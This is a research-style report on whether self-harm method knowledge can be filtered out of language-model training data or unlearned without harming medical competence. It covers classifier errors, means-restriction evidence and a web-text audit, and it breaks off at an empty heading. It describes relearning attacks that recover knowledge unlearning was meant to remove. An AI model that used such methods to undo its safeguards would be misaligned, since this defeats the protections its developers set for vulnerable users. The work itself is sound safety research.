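# Can knowledge of self-harm methods be removed from language models without harming their medical competence?

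## The question and the three ways of acting on a model's knowledge

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, including clinical guidelines, drug references and public-health reports, and it absorbs much of what they contain. The material that helps a model explain a prescription or recognise a poisoning also contains facts that could help a person in crisis hurt themselves. Developers would like to remove those facts without reducing the model's medical competence.

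In this report, method knowledge means information that would help a person carry out self-harm or suicide. Text that encourages suicide, such as a poem that glorifies it, may contain no method knowledge, while a neutral reference work may contain some. Medical competence means the ability to answer clinical, pharmacological and public-health questions correctly. The definition includes questions about overdose care and suicide prevention because a model could pass a licensing exam and still give a parent the wrong answer about what to do after a child has swallowed something.

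### Where a model's facts come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build models in stages. They first collect and clean the training text, then pretrain the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model picks up facts because they make the next token easier to predict, without anyone entering them directly.

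Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then stalled while they formed the internal circuits for looking up an individual by name, and the stall lasted longer when the data included more individuals. The models linked particular people to particular facts only after this stall. The researchers tested them on wordings they had not seen for that person, so a correct answer showed that a model had learned the fact rather than memorised a sentence. This makes a fact harder to remove, because deleting one statement of it achieves little if the fact appears elsewhere in the corpus in other words.

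A filter might succeed without catching every copy of a fact. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes models forgetting facts as pretraining goes on, and uses this to explain why they fail to learn facts that seldom appear. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, warn that models that learn efficiently might need only a few examples that a filter missed.

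Pretraining produces a base model, which is fluent and broadly informed but has no consistent way of answering people. Post-training teaches it how to respond. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of example requests and good replies. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this mostly elicits and formats abilities the model already has. Preference training often follows. In the version that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes, people rank alternative replies, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the language model to give replies that the second model scores highly.

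As a rule of thumb, models learn facts early in training and behavior late. But developers do fine-tune models on specialist material, and a filter that covered only the pretraining corpus would miss anything harmful in that material. Still, late training is a poor way to add facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new individuals, this quickly corrupted what the models had known about the old ones.

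### Three places to intervene

Pretraining filtering removes selected text from the corpus before training, so the model never learns from it. The developer may not discover that a filter was badly chosen until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train again from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, called filtering and rerunning pretraining impractical for this kind of reason. The objection is weaker for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter that used less than 1% of the computation of the training run.

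Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes it so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add a second condition to the definition: performance on unrelated tasks must stay as it was. One of the simpler methods, gradient difference, puts both aims into a single quantity for training to minimise:

training loss = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

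Loss here measures how badly the model predicts text. The minus sign means that training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. The other term keeps its predictions on the rest from getting worse, and the developer sets α to decide how much weight that term gets.

Refusal training happens in the same late stage of training that shapes the rest of a model's conversational behaviour. Developers show the model requests that it should decline or redirect, perhaps towards a crisis line, and reward it for doing so, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Many products also use separate software to screen users' messages and the model's replies, which doesn't change the model.

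### Knowing, telling and encouraging

A developer who worries about self-harm may want a model that lacks knowledge of methods, one that does not disclose them, or one that does not encourage their use. A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. A model with good refusal training retains the knowledge but does not disclose it. A model connected to a search engine can describe methods it has not learned, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Encouragement requires hardly any knowledge, since a model does harm if it agrees with a desperate person that nothing will improve.

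Regulators and companies already separate some of these. According to Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self harm material*, the British rules for protecting children online cover content that "promotes, encourages or provides instructions" for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's moderation tool for software developers returns separate scores for self-harm in general, for intent and for instructions.

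The separation matters because the interventions do not suit all three aims equally. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked well against scientific knowledge, but that other teams who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. They suggest that filtering works on knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a propensity, such as being toxic or going along with a harmful request, needs no precise facts and can emerge from almost anything. If they are right, filtering is unlikely to stop a model from encouraging self-harm. Knowledge of methods looks like a better target because it is precise, but it overlaps so much with ordinary medicine that it may not come from a small subset of documents.

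### Forget sets, retain sets and the errors of a filter

Every experiment of this kind needs a forget set, the knowledge it tries to remove, and a retain set, the knowledge it tries to keep. The forget set here would be knowledge of self-harm methods. The retain set would have to include the medical knowledge closest to it, because a retain set of history and physics questions would make almost any intervention look harmless.

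Filtering also needs a classifier, a program that decides which text to remove. Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 documents, of which 100 contain method knowledge. The classifier flags 150, and 90 of those are truly harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged text that is truly harmful, is 90/150, or 60%. Its recall, the share of truly harmful text that it flags, is 90/100, or 90%. Researchers often merge the two into one number, F1, their harmonic mean:

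F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72

Plain accuracy would be useless here, since a classifier that flagged nothing at all would be right about 99% of the documents.

The model may still learn self-harm methods from the ten harmful documents that the filter missed. The harm to its medical competence comes from losing the sixty harmless documents that the filter removed. These are unlikely to be a random sample of the harmless text, because a classifier for method knowledge will most often misclassify text that resembles it, such as guidance on treating overdoses.

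A classifier scores each text, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to remove it. If the developer in the example lowers the threshold until the filter flags 400 documents and catches 98 of the harmful ones, recall rises to 98%, precision drops to about 25%, and the corpus loses 302 harmless documents instead of 60. Rathi and Radford set their threshold where F1 was highest, which treats precision and recall as equally important. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed extra harmless text so that they would miss little harmful text. That is reasonable when the harmless text at risk is specialist virology, but harder to defend when it is emergency medicine.

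### Measuring what a model knows

Cross-entropy loss measures how much probability a model gave to the token that came next, and for a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. The average loss over many medical articles is a sensitive measure of how well a model predicts medical text, though some of that prediction depends on style and grammar.

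The loss means little without a baseline. Zucchet and colleagues could calculate one because they had invented their data. If 100 birthplaces are equally common, a model that has learned nothing about a given person can do no better than assign a 1% probability to the right one, which gives a loss of 4.6. A lower loss shows that the model has learned something about particular people. Experimenters can't calculate an exact baseline for real medical text, so they compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

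Multiple-choice accuracy is easier to interpret. With four options, guessing gives 25%, and a model that has lost the knowledge should score about that. A model whose score falls from 80% to 50% therefore still has a good deal of the knowledge. A score far below 25% is also suspicious, because a model must retain some trace of the knowledge to reliably avoid the right answer. Scores on small tests are noisier. Each test split in Deeb and Roger's experiments has 157 questions, so luck alone moves a guesser's score by about 3.5 points in either direction, and a score of 30% would not prove that the model had kept any knowledge.

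A model that knows nothing about a subject can also score well above the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a public test of biology related to biological weapons. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

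### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

Even with a true chance-level score, the knowledge may be absent, or it may still be in the weights while something keeps it from reaching the answer. The relearning test is designed to distinguish these cases by training the model a little more on the removed subject and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. It tends to return quickly if it was still in the weights, whereas a model that never had it must learn it from the beginning. An early study, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), used public articles to bring back knowledge that several unlearning methods had supposedly removed.

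Deeb and Roger saw that if knowledge returns after 500 training steps, the step count does not show whether the model remembered it or learned it afresh. They therefore split the forget set at random into facts T and facts V, unlearned both, retrained the model on T alone, and tested it on V. They chose facts that do not imply one another, so training on T cannot teach V and can only undo whatever was blocking access to both. If accuracy on V returns, the model had retained those facts despite the unlearning. For the unlearning methods they tried, most of the accuracy did return.

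They also define complete removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, so that a person who studied the weights would learn nothing about which year was right. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess. Much of medicine doesn't fit it, because a model that knows pharmacology well can infer facts it was never taught. Barez and colleagues raise this as a general limit on unlearning, since a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge that it kept.

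The test can mislead in both directions. If an attempt to recover the knowledge fails, a better attack might still succeed. If an attempt succeeds, that may not show that the model kept the knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that one attack, which optimises the model's input numerically, can produce knowledge the model has never seen. The practical meaning of a positive result also depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so the relearning test imitates a real attack. For a model that people can reach only through a company's website, the test serves mainly as a diagnosis.

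### Evidence from proxies

Most of the evidence concerns subjects other than self-harm. A direct experiment would need a large collection of text about self-harm methods for training and testing, which researchers could not safely publish. They instead use a proxy, a subject that is safer or easier to measure. O'Brien and colleagues used biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a whole, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

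Neither is a close match for self-harm methods. Knowledge relevant to biological weapons is technical and fairly self-contained, which may make it easier to filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering builds more durable safeguards when it removes an entire scientific domain than when it targets a niche topic. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that filtering may prevent complex harmful behaviour better than simple behaviour. Knowledge of self-harm methods is a small part of a large domain, and much of it is simple. The medical knowledge that Rathi and Radford tried to remove is what a self-harm filter would need to retain. Their experiment can show how thoroughly a filter removes medicine, but the difficulty with self-harm is removing a small part of medicine while leaving everything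 around it.

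## Where method knowledge appears in medical and public-health text

Method knowledge appears in medical and public-health text because doctors, pharmacists, coroners and public-health officials can't treat or prevent an injury without describing what causes it.

### Who needs the information

Poisoning guidelines are the clearest case of method knowledge in medical text. To decide whether a child can stay at home, a nurse on a poison helpline needs to know which exposures are dangerous, what symptoms to expect and how soon treatment must begin. Without those facts, the helpline would either send everyone to hospital or miss some of the people who need to go. Emergency doctors use the same facts to choose a treatment and decide how long to observe the patient.

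Prescribers and pharmacists need toxicity information to prevent harm. They check whether two medicines are dangerous together and whether a patient's other illnesses make an ordinary dose unsafe. When a patient has a history of self-harm, a careful prescriber also compares how dangerous the possible medicines would be in overdose, and may supply smaller amounts at a time. The prescriber needs this comparison to avoid guessing, but it would also inform someone planning self-harm.

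Forensic pathologists and coroners establish how a person died, which can mean describing what the person did and interpreting laboratory results. Families, courts and national statistics depend on their findings. *Preventing suicide* (2025), a World Health Organization (WHO) guide for the people who certify and code deaths, calls accurate data essential for setting priorities and evaluating policy. WHO estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, but only 86 of the 183 member states in its estimates had registration data good enough to use directly.

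Epidemiologists need suicide deaths broken down by method. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 systematic reviews of means restriction, policies that make a method harder to use. Their main outcome was the suicide rate by the restricted method, and they also looked for rises in other methods, in case people had switched. Both measures require death counts that record the method. The article names methods throughout, and a version that didn't would be of little use to a health ministry deciding what to restrict.

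Counselling on access to means applies the same idea to one household. A clinician asks a patient or family what is in the home and helps them remove it or lock it away. WHO's *LIVE LIFE Initiative for Suicide Prevention* includes limiting access to means among its four main interventions, and Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues (2011), in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, found substantial support for the view that easy access influences which method a person chooses. A family that asks a language model for help needs to know what to secure. Much of this advice deals with broad categories, such as locking up every medicine in the house, so a model could still give it after losing some detail, but not if a filter had removed every document connecting household products with suicide.

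### One threshold, two readers

A guideline for treating poisoning by a certain medicine may state an amount above which patients should go to hospital and below which they can usually stay at home. A clinician uses that number to decide when to act, but a person in crisis can learn from it how much is dangerous. Rewording the guideline doesn't prevent this, because both readers want the same number.

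An editor could take the number out and leave an instruction to contact a poison service after any overdose. That is sound advice for the public, and a parent would lose very little, but a junior doctor on a night shift would lose the information the guideline was written to provide. The harm from deletion therefore depends on who uses the model. The developer of a general chatbot might accept it, but the developer of a hospital tool could not, unless the tool looked up the guideline when asked. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can answer from a passage they are given, which suggests that this might work.

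Barez and colleagues reach a similar position by considering cybersecurity, where professionals need detailed information about vulnerabilities that others could misuse. They argue that such knowledge needs context-dependent controls as well as removal. In medicine, that would mean giving the threshold to hospital staff but not to anonymous members of the public. But many people with a legitimate reason to ask, including carers and students, have no credentials to show.

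### Fact, procedure and framing

Text about self-harm can contain a fact, such as that an exposure is dangerous, and a procedure, such as the steps for causing that exposure. It also has a framing, which may be clinical, sympathetic or encouraging. Some of these would be easier than others for a developer to delete while keeping the rest.

Framing is the easiest to separate from medicine because no clinician needs text that presents suicide as a solution. Deleting such text barely reduces medical competence, but it also leaves the facts about methods in place. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists, advises against romanticising suicide or presenting it as a way out. It separately advises against describing the method or location, even in a sober report. It also encourages stories about people who got through a crisis, and recommends giving information on where to find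 help, including in coverage of coroners' court cases.

Journalists can follow this advice because a news story rarely depends on the method. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies that compared coverage before and after a country or region introduced such guidelines. Reports were 33% more likely to leave out the method afterwards. Some research can also leave out this kind of detail. *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths* (Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) described search terms by category in its results table and withheld the exact wording because publishing it might do harm.

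Much of the procedural text could also be removed. A treatment guideline can explain how to reverse a poisoning without explaining how to cause one. The exceptions are forensic reports, which may reconstruct what a person did, and technical work on prevention, where describing what makes a safeguard effective also implies what would defeat it. Most users of a general model would not notice if these specialist documents were missing.

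Deleting procedures would achieve less than it seems, because some methods involve hardly any procedure. Mental health clinicians interviewed for *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* said that researching methods was the online behaviour patients most often disclosed. In the clinicians' experience, a few short facts about a method's effects and requirements mattered most to those patients. Poisoning guidelines and prescribing references exist to provide some of the same facts. Medical knowledge and method knowledge overlap mostly in facts like these, and deleting them to prevent harmful use would also make them unavailable for medical use.

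### Could a model work out what was deleted?

Deleting the facts may not work even if a developer accepts that loss. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes information that appears in the training data from latent information, which a model can produce by generalising from what it has seen. Its example is a high-school chemistry course, from which a capable student could derive the formulas of toxic molecules that no lesson mentioned. Deleting only the explicit statements would leave a model able to derive such formulas, and deleting all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would remove far too much.

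In medicine, the argument is that a competent model knows how drugs act on the body, how the body clears them and how effects grow with dose. If it can reason from these principles, it can work out which exposures are dangerous. Deleting statements about those dangers therefore achieves little unless the developer also deletes the pharmacology, which is part of the medical competence they wanted to protect.

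The argument is strong for facts that a pharmacologist could work out from the retained text alone, and weak for others. The pharmacologist could say in general terms which organ a drug would damage in excess, because that follows from how the drug works. A filter that keeps pharmacology therefore cannot remove this knowledge. But the pharmacologist could not derive the treatment threshold in the earlier example from theory alone. Researchers collect data from patients, and a committee then sets the threshold by weighing missed cases against needless treatment.

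Deleting the exact number could deprive doctors of it, yet the model might still be able to estimate it. The estimate would be too uncertain for medical use but could still endanger a person in crisis.

Experiments offer only indirect evidence on how often models would rebuild filtered knowledge from the text that remains. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked well against biology related to weapons, which suggests that models can't easily rebuild specialist knowledge this way. But they trained small models, and a model that reasons better can infer more from the same text. Zucchet and colleagues' experiments and Deeb and Roger's don't test this, because both teams chose facts that nobody could infer.

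When a filter misses a copy of a fact, the model can appear to have inferred that fact. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator whose developers had left unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of its training data. It could still draw the character, which also appeared in people's personal photographs. Toxicity facts similarly turn up in news stories, exam questions and fiction. A developer who finds that a model can still state a deleted fact would need to check for such copies before blaming inference, since a better filter would help only if the model had learned the fact from a copy.

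### Whether access to means and information affects suicide

Removing method knowledge is worth losing some medical competence only if it would prevent harm. The best evidence is about physical access to methods. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to restrict a product, so they compare suicide rates before and after a policy, sometimes using a place that did not adopt it as a control. They usually report a rate ratio, which is the rate afterwards divided by the rate before. A ratio of 0.80 means a fall of 20%, and a 95% interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no change.

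Steeg and colleagues found that several restrictions appeared to work. After one country limited pack sizes of a common over-the-counter medicine, hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by between 11% and 31% in five of six studies, though the early evidence on deaths was mixed. Bans on a class of toxic products preceded falls in overall suicide rates of between 7% and 45%. People sometimes switched methods. When 13 countries made another hazard less available, deaths from it fell in all of them, but deaths by other methods rose in eight. The 179 underlying studies were mostly observational, and Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they rejected.

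Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, looked for switching more directly, in 16 studies of restricted access to public places. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, asked whether information alone has an effect, by comparing deaths before and after news reports. These are their pooled results:

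| Event | Deaths counted | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Access restricted at a location | At that location | 0.09 (0.04–0.21) |
| Access restricted at a location | By the same method, anywhere in the area studied | 0.77 (0.65–0.92) |
| Access restricted at a location | All suicides | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) |
| News of a celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08–1.18) |
| News of a celebrity's suicide, with the method | By the same method | 1.30 (1.18–1.44) |
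| One more news report about suicide in general | All suicides | 1.002 (0.997–1.008) |

Deaths at the restricted locations fell by about 90%, and Too and colleagues found no clear rise at other sites. An earlier analysis of fewer studies found a 44% rise at nearby sites, but the fall at the restricted ones was larger. The result for all suicides is inconclusive and comes from only six studies. Such locations account for about 1% of suicides in Australia, so preventing every suicide there would barely change the total.

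The results on celebrity reporting are closer to the question about language models, because the news changed what people read, not their physical surroundings. The larger rise in deaths by the reported method suggests that the detail matters, but it does not show that readers learned anything new. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies of newly emerging methods that had been rare before the coverage, so most readers probably knew of the methods already. The reports may instead have drawn attention to them or led people to identify with the person who died. A model that answers a private question in neutral terms might have neither effect. The studies in the analysis also differed widely, and there were signs that journals had favoured positive results. Guidelines have changed what journalists write, but only three of the studies that Scotti Requena and colleagues found had measured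 suicides, too few for a firm conclusion about their effect on deaths.

Studies of online information provide even weaker evidence. *Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide* (Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues, 2024) used British clinicians' reports on patients who had died over 11 years. Clinicians could say whether the patient had used the internet in connection with suicide in 9,875 cases. Of these patients, 759 had done so, including 523 (about 5% of the 9,875) who had looked for information about methods. These figures are probably underestimates, since clinicians know only part of what patients do online. Because the study compared these patients with others who had also died by suicide, it can show that internet use was associated with a different pattern of methods, but not that the information raised anyone's risk of dying.

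Studies of search traffic disagree. *Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death* found that searches for pro-suicide websites rose and fell with suicide deaths in the United States between 2010 and 2021. In Britain, Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues asked people who had used mental health services which terms they had searched for, then compared the popularity of those terms with monthly deaths. Of 448 correlations, 18 were statistically significant, and none of those involved searches for material that promotes suicide. Some correlations were negative, with more searches preceding fewer deaths. Neither result is strong evidence of cause, because national search figures can't show whether the people who searched were the people who died, and a rise in distress would increase both searches and deaths.

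The case for restricting means is therefore good, while the case for restricting information is plausible but much less certain. A ban on a product affects even people who already know about it, whereas deleting a fact from one model leaves the product on sale and the fact on the web. *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* describes technical information about methods as highly accessible there. Removal could only help people who ask a model and don't look elsewhere when it can't answer.

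### How method knowledge differs from weapons knowledge

Much of the interest in removing knowledge from models comes from concern about weapons. A past US executive order, which Bogen and colleagues quote, cited the risk of models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An attacker has to design, obtain and produce a weapon, and a gap at any stage may stop the attempt. Barez and colleagues would call this a capability rather than a single fact, because it emerges when a model combines many pieces of knowledge.

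Method knowledge is often a single fact, which makes it easier to specify than a weapons capability. But a developer can't rely on removing one step of a longer process, and a single statement left behind may be enough to convey the method. Method knowledge is also widely published in text that ordinary people need.

In other ways, removing knowledge of self-harm methods may be easier than removing knowledge of weapons. Safeguards against weapons have to withstand a determined attacker who might retrain an open model or paste missing information into a prompt. A person in crisis is unlikely to retrain a model, and someone who can paste in a fact about a method already knows it. Resistance to relearning is therefore less important for self-harm, and an imperfect safeguard may still be worth having.

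The value of removing method knowledge from a model depends on whether people in crisis keep looking for it elsewhere. Studies of means restriction suggest that many do not, since deaths by other methods often don't rise enough to offset the fall, though population figures don't track individuals. People may also want help and information at the same time. Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues asked the 196 people who supplied search terms why they had gone online. More than half said they were looking for help and 69% said they were looking for methods, so at least 47 were looking for both. Most had seen a suicide-prevention message while searching, and nearly half of those had responded by calling a helpline or visiting a prevention website.

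## Whether classifiers can tell harmful self-harm text from useful text

Pretraining filtering and unlearning both depend on a classifier to find text that contains knowledge of self-harm methods. The developer then deletes that text or uses it as the forget set for unlearning. The classifier has to separate pages that would help someone hurt themselves from prescribing references, helpline pages and recovery stories that use much of the same vocabulary. The most direct test of this is *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft audit of web text.

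### Safe, topical and toxic pages

Many filters label text either safe or toxic. Mendu and colleagues think two labels are too few, because a filter that flags alarming words will label an article on suicide prevention toxic. They add a third label, topical, for text that discusses a harm neutrally, as news reports and clinical guidance do. They want to keep topical text and remove only toxic text, which promotes a harm or explains how to carry it out. Safe text has nothing to do with any of the harms they study. Each page gets one of the three labels in each of five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

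Topical pages in the self-inflicted category include recovery programmes, clinical guidelines on eating disorders and resources for addiction rehabilitation. Toxic pages include text that romanticises suicide, communities that promote eating disorders, and instructions for substance abuse. The toxic label therefore covers both encouragement and method knowledge, and the audit does not count them separately.

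The labels also depend on a page's intent. A poisoning guideline is labelled topical however much method knowledge it contains, so a classifier that applied the labels perfectly would keep it. That would protect medical competence but leave the method knowledge in the corpus. The audit can show whether a classifier recognises harmful intent around self-harm, which is easier than finding method knowledge wherever it appears.

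### The test on 491 pages

The team needed human-labelled pages to score a classifier. They drew a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni pick out every page with even a remote connection to one of the harms, which left about 50,000. From these they chose a sample spread across topics, then added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house specialists labelled each page independently and then discussed their disagreements. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In the self-inflicted category they found 38 topical pages and 12 toxic ones, the fewest toxic pages of any category.

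The team then wrote a more careful prompt, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, that has GPT-4 Omni assign the three labels itself. For toxic pages of any kind, this labeller had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. For self-inflicted harm, its recall was 0.83, but its precision was 0.59, the lowest of the five categories. Those figures imply that it correctly flagged 10 of the 12 toxic pages and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 479.

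Twelve pages are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval is about 55% to 95% for recall and about 36% to 78% for precision. The team also revised the prompt to improve its results on this set, so the prompt may do worse on new pages.

The harm to medical competence depends on which seven pages the labeller got wrong, and the published scores don't show which they were. If all seven were among the 38 topical pages on self-inflicted harm, the labeller would have wrongly marked 18% of the neutral writing on the subject as harmful. If they were harmful in some other way, such as pages advertising illegal drugs, removing them would not harm a medical model.

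### HarmFormer and the problem of borrowed labels

Running a large model over a whole training corpus takes a lot of computing power. Mendu and colleagues therefore had their labeller mark 3 million pages and used about 250,000 of them to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer reads at most 1,024 tokens of a page, so it can miss harmful text further down a long page.

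On self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer scored 0.88 for both precision and recall when tested against the labeller whose labels it was trained on. The labeller scored far lower, but it was tested against human experts, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. A precision of 0.88 means that the labeller also flagged 88% of the pages HarmFormer flagged. If the labeller wrongly marks a page about medication safety as toxic, the test counts a success when HarmFormer repeats the mistake and an error when it correctly keeps the page.

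As a rough estimate, if HarmFormer departs from the labeller at random, regardless of whether the labeller was right, its precision against human judgement would be little more than 0.88 × 0.59, or 52%, and its recall about 0.88 × 0.83, or 73%. It might do better, because a model trained on many labels can average out random mistakes. But a small model learns consistent mistakes as easily as correct rules, and some of the mistakes were systematic. Both classifiers had trouble with what the team calls reporting pages, which describe a harmful event or quote a hateful statement without endorsing it.

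HarmFormer was tested against human labels once, on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published for testing moderation tools. Its precision was 0.64 and its recall 0.84 for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm combined. The texts were sentences rather than web pages, and OpenAI's labelling rules differ from Microsoft's, so copied mistakes may not explain the whole drop in precision.

The labeller's performance depended heavily on the model that ran it. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages and the smaller Gemma 2 found 23%. All of these models are now old, and a current one would probably label more accurately than GPT-4 Omni did.

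### How common such pages are

The team also used the labeller to estimate how much harmful text there is, taking a million pages each from Common Crawl and from C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned corpora that developers use for pretraining. The figures are percentages of pages:

| Harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Toxic, FineWeb | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 | Topical, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
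| Self-inflicted | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Ideological | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Any harm | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

Although FineWeb is a cleaned corpus, its share of toxic pages on self-inflicted harm is nearly twice that of Common Crawl. Its quality filters remove shopping pages, which leaves proportionally more writing about health and society, and its keyword filters target sex and hate. Ordinary cleaning may therefore leave a developer with a higher proportion of self-harm text, both useful and harmful.

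Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation accounted for 91% of the toxic pages in this category. Pages that explain suicide methods are probably a small part of the 1.6%. All these figures include pages the labeller flagged by mistake.

Mendu and colleagues also gave six base models the openings of web passages, each cut off where a toxic continuation seemed most likely, and had the labeller judge what the models wrote next. When the opening was a neutral discussion of self-inflicted harm, about 15% of the continuations were toxic, the highest rate of any category. The team did not train a model on filtered text to see whether the rate would fall.

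### Why a rare target produces mostly false alarms

A classifier's precision depends on how common its target is, so a score from a small, carefully chosen test set can't be applied to the web. The following illustrative calculation uses the labeller's error rates from the 491 pages, and the other numbers are assumptions.

Take a corpus of a billion pages, and suppose that 5% of them, or 50 million, are hard pages like those in the test. That is the share of Common Crawl that survived the team's first, generous selection. Suppose that the classifier never flags anything in the other 95%, and that one page in 10,000 contains method knowledge, which makes 100,000 targets. Then:

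pages correctly removed = 100,000 × 10/12 ≈ 83,000

pages wrongly removed = 50,000,000 × 7/479 ≈ 730,000

precision = 83,000 / (83,000 + 730,000) ≈ 10%

Precision is lower here than the 59% measured in the test because targets are rarer. They make up only 0.2% of the hard pages, whereas toxic pages made up 2.4% of the test set, so at the same false-alarm rate, false alarms far outnumber correct detections. Precision also depends heavily on the guess about how common method knowledge is. It would be about 53% if one page in 1,000 contained such knowledge, and about 1% if one in 100,000 did. To reach 90% precision under the original guess, the developer would have to cut false alarms from one in 68 hard pages to about one in 5,400.

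The 730,000 lost pages are only 0.07% of the corpus, but most of them would probably be about self-harm. Topical pages on self-inflicted harm make up 0.4% of Common Crawl, or 4 million in a billion. If every false alarm were one of these pages, the filter would delete 18% of the neutral writing on self-harm. Common advice would still appear in the other 82%, so the facts most at risk would be those that appear on only a few pages.

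Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* when they ran a general safety classifier over roughly a trillion tokens of real training text. The classifier scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reread 975 of the documents that scored 5. It confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. The rest fell in between, so a score of 5 was a better sign of some harm than of severe harm. Typical false alarms included source code, spam and safety data sheets, which describe the hazards of chemical products and what to do after exposure. Poison helplines need references like these data sheets, which may also contain knowledge of self-harm methods.

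Minder and colleagues mostly used the classifier's scores to decide where to add ethical commentary to the training text, so a false alarm did little harm. It would do more harm if a developer deleted the flagged pages. Their audit covered all harms together, used another model as the judge, and did not look for harmful pages that the classifier had scored as safe.

Low precision is partly fixable. In the illustration, a developer could have a stronger model reread the 813,000 flagged pages, less than 0.1% of the corpus, and put the useful ones back. This would not catch the 17,000 harmful pages that the classifier missed, because the stronger model would reread only flagged pages. The stronger model would also need a clear standard for what counts as method knowledge, and people disagree about that.

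In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a panel of human raters and a language model each labelled examples used for safety training. The raters agreed closely on an example's topic, with a kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less on whether it named a specific method (0.46) or gave actionable steps (0.45). The model found all 30 examples that the panel thought contained actionable steps, but it also flagged 43 others, so its precision was 41%. It did much better at spotting specific methods, missing 2 of the 103 examples the panel had marked and wrongly flagging 9 others. It also filed 4 of the 40 self-harm examples under chemistry and biology.

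The examples covered many harms and were not web pages, so the numbers won't apply exactly to filtering web pages about self-harm. Still, they suggest that finding text about self-harm is fairly easy, but judging whether it would help someone harm themselves is hard even for people. A filter meant to remove knowledge of methods and keep medical knowledge would have to make that judgment on every page. A better model can apply a definition more consistently, but the developer has to choose the definition, and strict and loose definitions would delete different parts of medicine.

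### Whose text the filters remove

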